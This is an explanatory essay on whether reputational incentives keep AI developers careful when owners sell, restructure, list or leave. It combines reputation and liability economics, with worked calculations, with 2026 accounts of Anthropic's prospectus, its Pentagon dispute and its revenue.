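# Can reputation keep AI developers careful when owners change or leave?

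## What is the claim that reputation keeps AI developers careful?

Companies that build advanced AI systems make many decisions that outsiders cannot check, such as how long to test a model before release or how much to spend on security. A common argument in AI policy is that these companies will be careful even where no law forces them to be, because a reputation for carelessness would lose them customers, staff, capital and political goodwill. Economists have long made the same argument about the safety of consumer products.

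A developer's reputation is what outsiders believe about its future conduct, based on what they have seen it do. It rests partly on safety undertakings, which are public promises about how the developer will test, release or restrict its systems. A lapse is a decision to save money or time by taking less care than the developer has led outsiders to expect. Lapses and accidents can each happen without the other.

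The claim is that a developer takes care because it foresees that outsiders would learn of a lapse and withdraw something it values. This assumes, though people seldom say so, that whoever chooses between care and savings today will still own the company, or at least still have something to lose, when the penalty comes.

Two well-known episodes fit the first two links. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) recall in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* that Google adjusted its AI search summaries in 2024 after one of them suggested putting glue on pizza and the story spread. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dropped contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it after the news site Vox exposed them. Both companies made these changes after the problems became public, so the episodes are weaker evidence for the third link, which concerns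 care taken before anyone is looking.

### The basic concepts, in a garage

For example, a customer who takes a car to a neighbourhood garage for new brake pads cannot see whether the mechanic also checked the brake lines. Economists call this kind of unseen care a hidden action. The customer has to infer it from results, and brakes usually work for a while whether or not the lines were checked. The customer also cannot directly see whether the mechanic is competent or honest. Economists call a lasting trait like this a hidden type.

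If the customer comes back every year and talks to the neighbours, the customer and the mechanic are playing a repeated game, a model in which the same parties meet again and again, so that conduct today can bring reward or punishment later. How much the mechanic cares about those later consequences depends on the discount factor, written d, which is the value today of one unit of profit next period and lies between 0 and 1. A profit of $100 next year is worth $90 now at d = 0.9 but only $50 at d = 0.5, which makes skipping the brake lines today much more tempting.

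Ten years of sound brakes may show that the mechanic had good reason to be careful, in which case the record is a poor guide once that reason goes. Or they may show that the mechanic is skilled and honest, in which case the record is a good guide for as long as that mechanic does the work. Suppose the mechanic plans to sell the garage in spring and retire. The sign over the door and most of the customers will stay. Skipping checks over the winter saves money, and the complaints will reach the new owner. A mechanic who does this is running down the garage's reputation, which means profiting from trust built earlier while no longer doing what earned it.

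### Who can punish an AI developer

Business customers can cancel a contract, delay one or ask for better terms, and a few of them may matter a great deal. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, depends for a large part of its revenue on its distribution channels and a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft. Individual consumers have less influence. They can drop a subscription or switch to another chatbot, but they rely heavily on the media to learn when they should.

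Staff can stop working for a developer. They can also tell others how much care it takes, which the other audiences can't see for themselves. A researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation, according to the news site The State of AI, and later resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Coxon as saying of two leading developers, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

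Investors can refuse capital or demand a higher return, but they mostly react to losses they expect other audiences to cause. Rolfes, an analyst who discusses Anthropic in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, expects that a safety failure would hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or damage to the trust of business customers.

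Governments buy AI services and can restrict their sale. One audience for a developer's reputation may also prompt another to act. Nolan (2026) recounts in *The week that changed AI* that the US government's crackdown on Anthropic's models in June 2026 began with a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon.

Rival developers can withhold cooperation. A company that believes its competitors are cutting corners has less reason to hold back, so one developer's lapse can lead the others to show less restraint. Some rivals are also customers. Hale (2026), in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, described two of them trying to reduce their reliance on outside AI, a motive unrelated to any lapse.

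But withdrawal makes a developer careful only if it follows carelessness, and each of these audiences also cares about other things. The US government, as a customer, punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War says it has since moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

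Businesses can push the same way, more gently. Many want suppliers to retain none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise, worked out with more than 100 customers, that stores the data in cloud systems the customer controls. Until it was ready, eligible customers would get zero retention on two of Anthropic's strongest models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts data retention among the reasons for what he considers a weak third quarter, with growth of "only" 45 per cent over three months.

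Some people who could be harmed also have no business to withdraw, because they aren't customers. For example, a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes was never a customer of the garage that serviced it.

### The claim in a developer's own words

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file with US regulators before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. Its list of risks contains most of the reputation argument. The company warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, raising the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" that could hurt the business, as Ortutay reported. Ortutay also reported that the company courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. A developer that attracts customers this way has more to lose from a safety lapse than one that competes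 on price.

The passages on the Pentagon dispute provide the second link. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or ask for extra contractual protections.

These statements are stronger evidence than advertising, as The State of AI points out, because a company makes them to prospective investors and is legally liable for them. But liability also gives a company a reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of, and such a list doesn't show which dangers are most serious. The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic's managers see the connection between safety, reputation and revenue, but poor evidence of how much it affects what they do. Mowshowitz, a critical reader of the filing,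 thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business.

One warning in Anthropic's prospectus counts against the argument. In a passage that Ortutay quoted, the company wrote that even if its own models do no harm, a serious accident with any developer's frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) could bring "broad reputational damage" on the whole industry. If outsiders blame all developers for one developer's lapse, careful developers share the damage and the careless one bears only part of it. Developers then have a reason to want rules for everyone, but less reason to spend on their own precautions.

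The prospectus is also meant to cover harm to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. Reputation has the same limitation, because it penalizes the company for harming others only when someone who can withdraw support notices the harm.

### Why the incentive may be weaker in AI

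Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the argument and its limits in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They began with the economics of product safety. If a company and its consumers both know how safe its product is, consumers will pay less for a dangerous product or refuse it. Unsafe releases also damage the company's reputation and invite lawsuits and regulation. A company with a long enough time horizon expects to deal repeatedly with customers, regulators and others who care about safety, so it should treat the benefits of careful development as its own.

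Askell and colleagues concluded that AI developers have these same incentives, but that the incentives appear weaker than in other industries, in large part because buyers and developers lack information about risk. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software. They could wait and judge a model by its failures, but some failures may be catastrophic or irreversible. Developers may not know how risky a system is either, and an overconfident developer will underinvest in safety without intending to deceive anyone.

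AI can also harm people who did not buy it, as when biased software for assessing defendants before trial harms the accused. A very large disaster could cost more than the developer can pay, and since a company cannot lose more than it has, it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Nolan quotes a similar warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

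They argued that competition makes matters worse. Testing takes time, and where the first to market gains most, a developer that cuts its testing improves its position and tempts its rivals to do the same. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom in this way. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

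Askell and colleagues reasoned from the structure of the market and did not measure the incentive in AI or anywhere else. They deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions, treating companies as if they cared only about profit, though they said they did not believe this. They wrote in 2019, before ChatGPT, when there was little law aimed at AI. The condition about the time horizon has aged least.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues later modeled the chain mathematically to test whether publicity alone could replace regulation. Developers in the model choose to make safe or unsafe products, and safety costs extra. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free news outlet whose verdicts are no more accurate than a coin toss, or pay for one that investigates. Strategies that do well spread through each population.

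Publicity can sustain safe development in this model, but not reliably. With the paper's standard values, the good outlet is right 90 per cent of the time and safety costs a developer a quarter of what it gains from each adoption. The payoffs then imply that safe development is worthwhile only while at least about 31 per cent of users follow that outlet. Once most products are safe, users stop paying for information and trust every developer, so unsafe developers move in until checking becomes worthwhile again. In runs from more than a million starting points, 38.6 per cent ended with no safe products and no users. The model covers only harm to users, not to society at large, and does not include owners who might sell.

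Related work models more of the real setting. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds regulators, who can enforce the rules at a cost or choose not to, and whom journalists can also investigate. *Trust or Check?* (2026) has users and developers interact repeatedly, so that users can decide how often to monitor a system they have come to trust.

### Four events that separate the decision from the penalty

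The garage owner who retires in spring has several counterparts among AI developers.

When the whole company is sold, the owners receive the price when the deal closes. If a lapse comes to light afterwards, the buyer bears the loss. The seller shares it only if the buyer suspected the lapse and paid less, which is hard when the buyer couldn't see how careful the seller was. A buyer who wanted the technology or the engineers more than the company's reputation also has little reason to protect that reputation.

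A **change of legal form** can leave the same executives in place but change whom they answer to and who receives the profits. For example, a developer controlled by a charity might become a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The old board may have made a safety promise that it no longer has the power to keep, and the new directors inherit that promise without having staked their own reputations on it. If they break it, part of the loss falls on people who relied on the earlier arrangement, such as donors or staff who took lower pay for the sake of the mission.

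A **stock market listing** spreads ownership among shareholders who decide very little and can sell within the day. It also lets early owners turn a good reputation into cash before anyone has tested it, though existing holders were selling only about 2.4 per cent of the shares on offer when Anthropic (2026) priced the offering for its November 2026 listing. Voting power can also be separate from financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company that the co-founders organised, with 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits. Such a share protects its holders from investors who want the company to cut corners, but it does not by itself expose them to the financial loss on which the reputation argument depends. That exposure depends on how much ordinary stock the founders own and how long they keep it.

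**Exit by closure or departure** is the clearest case. A company that is about to close has no future sales to lose, and the people it has harmed may be unable to recover anything from it. When only the leaders leave, the company remains and takes the blame for their decisions. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the start-up, which remains bound by its old promises and keeps any remaining customers. The leaders' personal reputations follow them, which may restrain those who expect their next employer to ask about their last job. This works only if outsiders can tell who made the careless decision.

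## When does the prospect of future business make caution pay?

The reputation argument is strongest when the owner never sells, leaves or closes the company. Such an owner bears the whole penalty for a lapse, so caution pays exactly when the expected penalty exceeds the savings from being less careful. A short calculation gives this condition, and economists use models of reputation to explain where its terms come from and when they shrink.

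### The basic condition

If a developer that customers trust earns a profit of p every year, the value of its reputation is the sum of these profits, discounted by a factor of d per year. This sum is V = p + d × p + d × d × p and so on, which equals p/(1 − d). With p = 10 and d = 0.9, V is 100.

Now suppose the developer can skip a precaution and save g. With probability q customers find out and leave, and profit is zero from the following year on. The profits at risk are worth d × V today, so care pays if

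g ≤ d × q × V.

With q = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18. A developer that earns 10 a year will give up a saving of 18 to protect its reputation but will take a saving of 19. The limit is the same for a developer that plans to skip the precaution every year until customers find out. If it saves 18 a year on top of its profit of 10, its expected earnings are worth 100, the same as if it were careful.

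The table gives the largest saving that reputation can deter when p = 10.

| Chance that customers find out | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| q = 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 38 |
| q = 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 45 | 95 |
| q = 1 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 190 |

Doubling the chance of discovery, q, doubles the limit. The limit rises faster as the discount factor, d, approaches 1, and it more than doubles when d rises from 0.9 to 0.95. At d = 0.5, even certain discovery deters only savings of up to one year's profit.

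Delay weakens the incentive too. If a lapse takes five years to come out instead of one, the limit falls from 18 to about 12, and to about 6 if only half the customers then leave. Growth strengthens the incentive. If profits grow by 5 per cent a year and the saving stays the same, the limit rises from 18 to about 34. A fast-growing AI developer may therefore have much more to protect than one with the same current profits and no growth, and even a developer that loses money today can satisfy the condition if it expects large profits later.

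### Why customers have to pay extra

The calculation starts from a given profit p. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how large that profit has to be and why competition doesn't remove it. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period (q = 1 in the notation above).

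Even under these conditions, firms cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good work, because an honest firm then makes no profit and loses nothing when its customers leave. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for any quality they can't check before buying. The better product is never sold, even though customers would have paid what it costs to make.

Klein and Leffler's solution is for the firm to charge a price above cost. The premium must be large enough that p is at least g × (1 − d)/(d × q), where (1 − d)/d is the interest rate, about 11 per cent when d = 0.9. At that rate, a firm that could save 18 by cheating must earn 2 a year if discovery is certain, and 10 a year if the chance of discovery is one in five. Klein and Leffler compared this premium to "protection money" that customers pay to make the firm keep its promises. A high price also makes cheating more profitable,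 because each badly made unit sells for more. They found that, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, a large enough premium still works unless cheating lets the firm expand its output by more than 20 times.

In the model, new firms cannot enter such a market by undercutting the price, as they normally would, because customers take a lower price as a sign that the seller intends to cheat. Firms compete instead by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive sign. This spending works like collateral on a loan, since a firm that cheats forfeits it. Assets the firm can resell give no such assurance. By this logic, a developer that rents its computing power by the month has put up less collateral than one that has built a data centre it would struggle to sell.

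Askell and colleagues were concerned that a race between AI developers leaves less time for testing. A price war would also weaken the incentive to be careful, even if developers had plenty of time, because it removes the profit that a careless developer would lose.

Customers also have to think the extra quality is worth the premium. Klein and Leffler expected this to hold for products such as drugs, where buying more of a poor version is no substitute for a good one. Customers are less likely to pay extra for precautions that mainly protect strangers.

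Klein and Leffler acknowledged that real customers communicate less well than the ones in their model. People forget, and new customers arrive who don't know a firm's past. Both raise the short-run gain from cheating, and therefore the price premium needed to keep a firm honest. Growth thus increases the future profits that an AI developer stands to lose, but it also brings in many customers who never heard about its last lapse.

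### How a small chance of real commitment affects other firms

Care can pay when the basic condition holds, but firms may still not take care, because the reward depends on what customers expect. If customers assume that a developer will be careless whatever it has done before, care earns it nothing, so it takes none and the customers turn out to be right.

In their survey *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) list four things that determine how well reputation works: the seller's discount factor, how fast buyers learn, how strongly demand responds to reputation, and how uncertain buyers are about the seller. The basic condition already covers the first three. Models of hidden types add buyers' uncertainty, which can help solve the problem of pessimistic customers.

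The early models were about price wars. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) studied an established firm that faces a possible competitor in each of a series of markets. If a competitor enters, fighting it costs the firm 1, while sharing the market costs nothing. If the competitor stays out, the firm earns more than 1. Suppose everyone knows that the firm cares only about profit, and everyone knows which market comes last. Then competitors will not believe a threat to fight in the last market and, by backward reasoning, will not believe it in any earlier market either.

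Kreps and Wilson then assumed that competitors slightly suspect the firm enjoys fighting. This gives an ordinary firm a reason to fight too, because giving way once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy fighting, and every later competitor would enter. Suppose competitors think there is a one in ten chance that the firm enjoys fighting, and will enter only if they think a fight is less likely than not. The ordinary firm would fight any competitor in all but the last four markets. If the chance were only one in a thousand, it would still fight in all but the last ten.

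In product safety, a developer that would take care even if care were never profitable is the counterpart of the firm that enjoys fighting. As long as customers think such a developer might exist, an opportunistic one has a reason to take the same care, because one exposed lapse would show customers that it is opportunistic.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by letting competitors suspect that the firm follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. They explained that reputation needs some doubt about the firm's motives, because observers who are certain of those motives learn nothing from its past and have no reason to expect a pattern to continue. A little doubt makes past conduct informative and a good record valuable. The record is worth more when the discount factor is higher and when the firm has more occasions left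 to use it.

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) extended the idea well beyond price wars. They showed that if there is any chance that a firm is committed to the conduct it would most like to promise, a sufficiently patient firm can earn almost as much as if everyone knew it was committed. Manea's lecture slides, *Reputation* (2016), prove this by counting the periods in which customers can remain doubtful.

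For example, suppose customers initially see a 1 per cent chance that a developer is committed to care, and trust it whenever they think care is more likely than not. Each time they doubt the developer and then see it take care, their estimate of that chance at least doubles. It can rise from 1 per cent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64, but another doubling would take it past 100. Customers can therefore doubt a consistently careful developer in at most six periods. Even if the developer earns nothing in those periods, it is guaranteed at least 94 per cent of a committed developer's average profit when d = 0.99, but only 53 per cent when d = 0.9.

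These results are encouraging for AI because they require only a small chance that some developers are sincere. But they apply equally to any other conduct outsiders might expect of a firm. In the 1982 papers, the firm has a reputation for ruining its competitors. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis advise researchers to ask "reputation for what", and the Pentagon dispute shows why this matters for AI. A developer that wants government contracts may gain more from a reputation for never refusing a customer than from one for caution.

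### Why a good record can stop working

The 1989 result assumes that customers can see what the firm does. Usually they see only outcomes, which also depend on luck. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Fudenberg and Levine showed that a patient firm can still do nearly as well as a committed one, measured from the start of its life. But in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that the reputation effect eventually disappears.

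Caution pays less as customers grow more confident that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 95 per cent chance of a trouble-free year and a careless one has an 80 per cent chance. After one bad year, a customer who was 50 per cent sure that the developer was careful will be only 20 per cent sure. A customer who was 99.9 per cent sure will still be 99.6 per cent sure and will put the bad year down to luck. A developer whose customers are that confident can skip a precaution with almost no harm to its reputation.

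An opportunistic firm therefore starts to cut corners once its reputation is secure. No single lapse changes customers' minds much, but the bad results add up over the years until customers learn that the firm is opportunistic. Cripps and colleagues showed that this must happen eventually, unless the reputation is for something the firm would do even if customers knew its type. If customers could see the firm's decisions directly, a reputation could last forever, because one lapse would reveal that the firm is opportunistic.

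The two theorems are compatible. Levine and Fudenberg considered increasingly patient firms and added up their profits from the beginning, while Cripps and colleagues held a firm's patience fixed and followed it into the distant future. Their theorem doesn't specify when the collapse happens, and a very patient firm may be careful for a long time before it does.

Cripps and colleagues suggested that models of lasting reputations need a continuing source of new doubt about a firm, such as occasional changes in its character. Customers would then take a bad year seriously, because it could mean that the firm had changed. AI developers may benefit from this more than most companies, because they often replace their products and sometimes lose senior staff, which gives customers good reason not to rely on an old record. A change of owner could also renew the doubt, if customers noticed the change.

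Competition may keep customers alert as well. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) responds to Bengt Holmström's earlier argument that a monopolist will slacken once its customers are convinced of its quality. In Hörner's model there are many firms, some of them incapable of good work, and customers can switch for free. Customers care whether their firm is better than its rivals. Since the surviving rivals all have spotless records, customers leave a firm after one bad result, even if they still think it is probably a good firm. An earlier draft (Hörner, 1999) gives restaurants as the standard example.

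Firms in this model charge less than cost at first and more than cost later. The early losses discourage anyone who plans to enter, do poor work and disappear. In the simplest version, the eventual premium equals the cost of good work, multiplied by the interest rate and divided by a measure of how clearly results reveal effort. If that measure is 0.2 and d = 0.9, the premium is about 56 per cent of the cost. The profit of 10 and the saving of 18 in the basic example have the same ratio, although Hörner's assumptions are quite different.

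Klein and Leffler's warning about low prices still applies, because competition in Hörner's model helps only by giving customers other firms to switch to. Prices in the model stay above cost because customers also distrust a firm that charges too little. Buyers of AI services may be less suspicious of low prices.

Hörner's solution ruins good firms that are merely unlucky. If careful firms have a trouble-free year 95 per cent of the time, one in 20 of them fails every year. The solution also stops working when customers can't easily switch, and it weakens if a firm can keep disappointed customers by offering a discount. It probably works better for consumer chatbots than for business services. A person can try another chatbot in minutes, but a company that has built its software around one developer's model may tolerate several bad results before it switches.

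### When the harm is larger than the company

Askell and colleagues pointed out that a company can't lose more than it has. This limit applies even if everyone sees the harm and knows who caused it. In the basic example, customers can at most take away all profits after this year, which are worth 90.

Suppose a precaution costs 5 and reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would do harm of 1,000, so the precaution is worth 10 to society, twice its cost. But the developer itself would lose only 90 in an accident, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by 0.9, and it declines to spend the 5. It would make the same choice if the accident did harm of a million, because its own loss would still be 90. For the precaution to pay, the company's reputation would have to be worth about 556.

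Reputation works better against smaller, more frequent accidents. Suppose another precaution also costs 5, but reduces the chance of an accident with harm of 100 by ten percentage points. It is again worth 10 to society. If this accident would also drive away every customer, the precaution saves the developer an expected loss of 9, so the developer takes it. A developer that responds only to reputation may therefore work hard to prevent common, embarrassing failures and neglect rare disasters, even when preventing either would benefit society equally.

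The legal scholar Steven Shavell described the same problem in accident law in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person with assets of $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it could never pay for most of it. The company might also spend too little on running the plant safely. In Shavell's model, a company that is liable for every accident it causes takes more care the more assets it has, and none if its assets are low enough.

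Lawsuits can add to the penalty from lost customers, but they don't remove the cap. If the developer in the example also owned cash and equipment worth 100, and would lose it all after the accident, its expected saving from the precaution would rise from 0.9 to 1.9, still well below the cost of 5.

Insurance could cover the rest, but companies in this position have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 buys full cover for a $100,000 claim, 70% of the premium pays for losses the victims would otherwise have borne. Governments can require companies to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such rules may keep some companies with few assets out of activities they should be allowed to carry on. Compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful if insurers can't tell how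 careful those companies are.

Shavell found that companies have more to gain from taking proper care when they are liable only for negligence. Proper care then removes their liability altogether, whereas if they must pay for every accident, extra care only makes payment less likely.

The same reasoning applies to customers. Suppose the developer's customers are worth 90 to it and the precaution costs 5. If only an accident can reveal that the developer skipped the precaution, skipping it raises the chance of losing all its customers by one percentage point. That is an expected loss of 0.9, which is less than 5, so the developer skips it. If inspectors have a one-in-five chance of discovering the omission, and customers leave when they hear about it, the expected loss is 18 and the developer pays for the precaution.

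## Do customers, staff and investors punish AI developers for lapses?

The basic condition for caution assumes that customers leave once they learn of a lapse. If only one customer in ten leaves, the largest saving that reputation can deter falls to about a tenth. How strongly people react therefore matters as much as their chance of finding out.

Customers' reactions are hard to measure. Revenue at the leading developers has grown so fast that a boycott could cost them billions of dollars without being visible in the totals. A company that fears losing customers may also give way before they leave, which leaves few punishments to count. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention a case of this kind from 2019, when the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to confidential recordings from its voice assistant, Siri. After a public backlash, Apple apologised and started asking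 users to opt in before anyone reviewed their recordings. Apple evidently expected some harm from doing nothing, but we can't tell from the episode how many customers would have left.

In 2026 a US government department imposed a large and well-documented penalty on an AI developer for keeping a restriction rather than for a lapse.

### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

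Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

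As an unhappy customer, the government went well beyond cancelling a contract and tried to stop other customers from buying from Anthropic. Hegseth designated the company a risk under two separate laws and ordered military contractors not to do any business with it, and President Trump banned its products across the government.

The courts have so far disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, which CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* describes as unconstitutional punishment of protected speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US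 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

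The majority opinion helps explain why a safety restriction can damage a reputation. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and make important military operations fail. Someone worried about surveillance could see Anthropic's refusal as proof that it keeps its word, but to a military buyer it was a sign that the product might not work when needed. Other developers could learn from the dispute that refusing the government is damaging, but they would learn nothing about the consequences of carelessness.

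### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before its stock market listing, according to Defense News. This is a claim rather than a measurement, and the company had reason to stress the harm because it was suing over the designation at the time.

The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about a day. If the company did lose billions, nearly all of the loss must have come from other buyers, such as contractors, other agencies and businesses that wanted to stay out of the dispute.

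Total sales still rose steeply. Coatue's *our continued partnership with anthropic*, a post by one of the company's investors, puts run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion in February 2026, before the designation, and $47 billion in May, after it. Customers in general clearly didn't abandon Anthropic, but its own claim could still be true. For example, if run-rate revenue would have reached $50 billion without the dispute, Anthropic was losing business at a rate of $3 billion a year while its sales more than tripled. The totals also don't show whether some customers chose Anthropic because it had refused.

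Figures on individual customers have the same weakness. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, which means that a group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much in total as a year earlier, even after some had left or cut back. If customers who accounted for a tenth of the original spending had left in protest, the rest would have needed to spend ten times as much as before to produce the same figure, which is quite possible in a market growing this fast.

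Sacra's other figures show that Anthropic depends heavily on its large customers. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and together they supplied 74 per cent of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers made up roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none exceeded 10 per cent. By leaving, those five could therefore punish Anthropic about as severely as all of its smaller customers together.

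### Do buyers follow trust or capability?

Sales have moved with the quality of new models. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35 per cent during part of the third quarter of 2026, to more than $40 billion, according to a news report quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. The report credited the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, after a slow start to the year. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly on a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. Users disliked three successive versions of Opus, one of its main models, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

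Price also affects which models customers choose. Ramp, a corporate credit card company, uses billing data from 70,000 businesses to estimate which AI models they pay for. Willison reproduces its breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0 per cent and the older Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3 per cent. Fable, which is more expensive, had a smaller share than either, and Willison thinks its price limited that share.

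Heavy spending on new models is consistent with customers trusting the developer, so it doesn't show that they care only about capability and price. A business that moves its work to a model released last month is relying largely on the developer's own assurances, because few outsiders have had time to find the problems. A wary customer would wait until they had. Buyers may be choosing the most capable model from a short list of developers they consider safe enough, in which case a serious lapse could still remove a developer from the list.

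Sales totals can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare customers who heard about a lapse with similar customers who didn't, during a period when no developer released a major model.

Buyers will probably also respond more to capability than to safety, even if they value both equally, because capability is easier to observe. A company can try two models on its own work in an afternoon and see which does better, but it cannot see how long each developer spent on testing. Askell and colleagues worried about this lack of information in 2019.

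The safety research that developers publish gives some indirect evidence about what they think outsiders will notice. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) assumed, without measuring either effect, that a reputation for safe development probably helps a company attract talent and customers. They sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, which means training models on people's judgments of their answers. The standard method makes chatbots less likely to offend users, which protects the company from embarrassment. Only one paper was about deliberately building deceptive models to test safety techniques on, and none was about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

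This is roughly the pattern to expect if developers worked hardest on the failures their customers see. A desire to make chatbots more helpful explains it about as well, since human feedback does that too. Companies also keep some safety research private, so a count of papers may misstate what they work on.

### Investors react to sales

Investors had plenty of warning before they bought shares in Anthropic. In September 2026 one of its researchers quit and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", which prompted Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. In October the company warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported.

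The offering went ahead in November. Anthropic announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. This included all 147 million extra shares that the underwriters, the banks managing the sale, had an option to buy. In May, less than three months after the designation, the company had raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion.

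Strong demand doesn't prove that investors ignored the danger, because they might have paid more for the same company without that danger. But they had little reason to pay less for the shares because of the worst outcomes. An accident that devastated the world economy would also ruin whatever else they might have bought, so that risk hardly makes Anthropic a worse choice than another company.

Smaller incidents are easier to study. Economists use event studies, which estimate how a company's share price would have moved on a given day without the news, usually from the movement of the whole market. They treat the difference between the actual and estimated movements as the effect of the news. If a share falls by 3 per cent on a day when it would normally have fallen by 1 per cent, the estimated effect is a loss of 2 per cent. The method requires traded shares, which Anthropic didn't have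 until November 2026. It also works poorly for a company like Google, whose share price depends on many other businesses.

When Anthropic's disappointing third-quarter revenue became known, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied a fall of about 4 per cent in the company's value, according to Mowshowitz. At the May valuation, that is nearly $39 billion, more than twice the quarter's revenue. Bettors are not the same people as shareholders, but the implied loss shows how much weak sales can cost owners. A lapse that drove customers away could cost them just as much, but if customers stayed, shareholders would have much less reason to sell.

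### When can publicity keep developers safe?

Investors therefore depend on customers, and most customers learn of a lapse only if someone tells them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model the media as a "soft regulator" and show how many customers have to listen.

In the model, only users who follow the reliable news outlet reward safety, because they adopt a product only if that outlet calls it safe. The other users adopt everything, adopt nothing or follow a worthless outlet, so they treat safe and unsafe developers alike.

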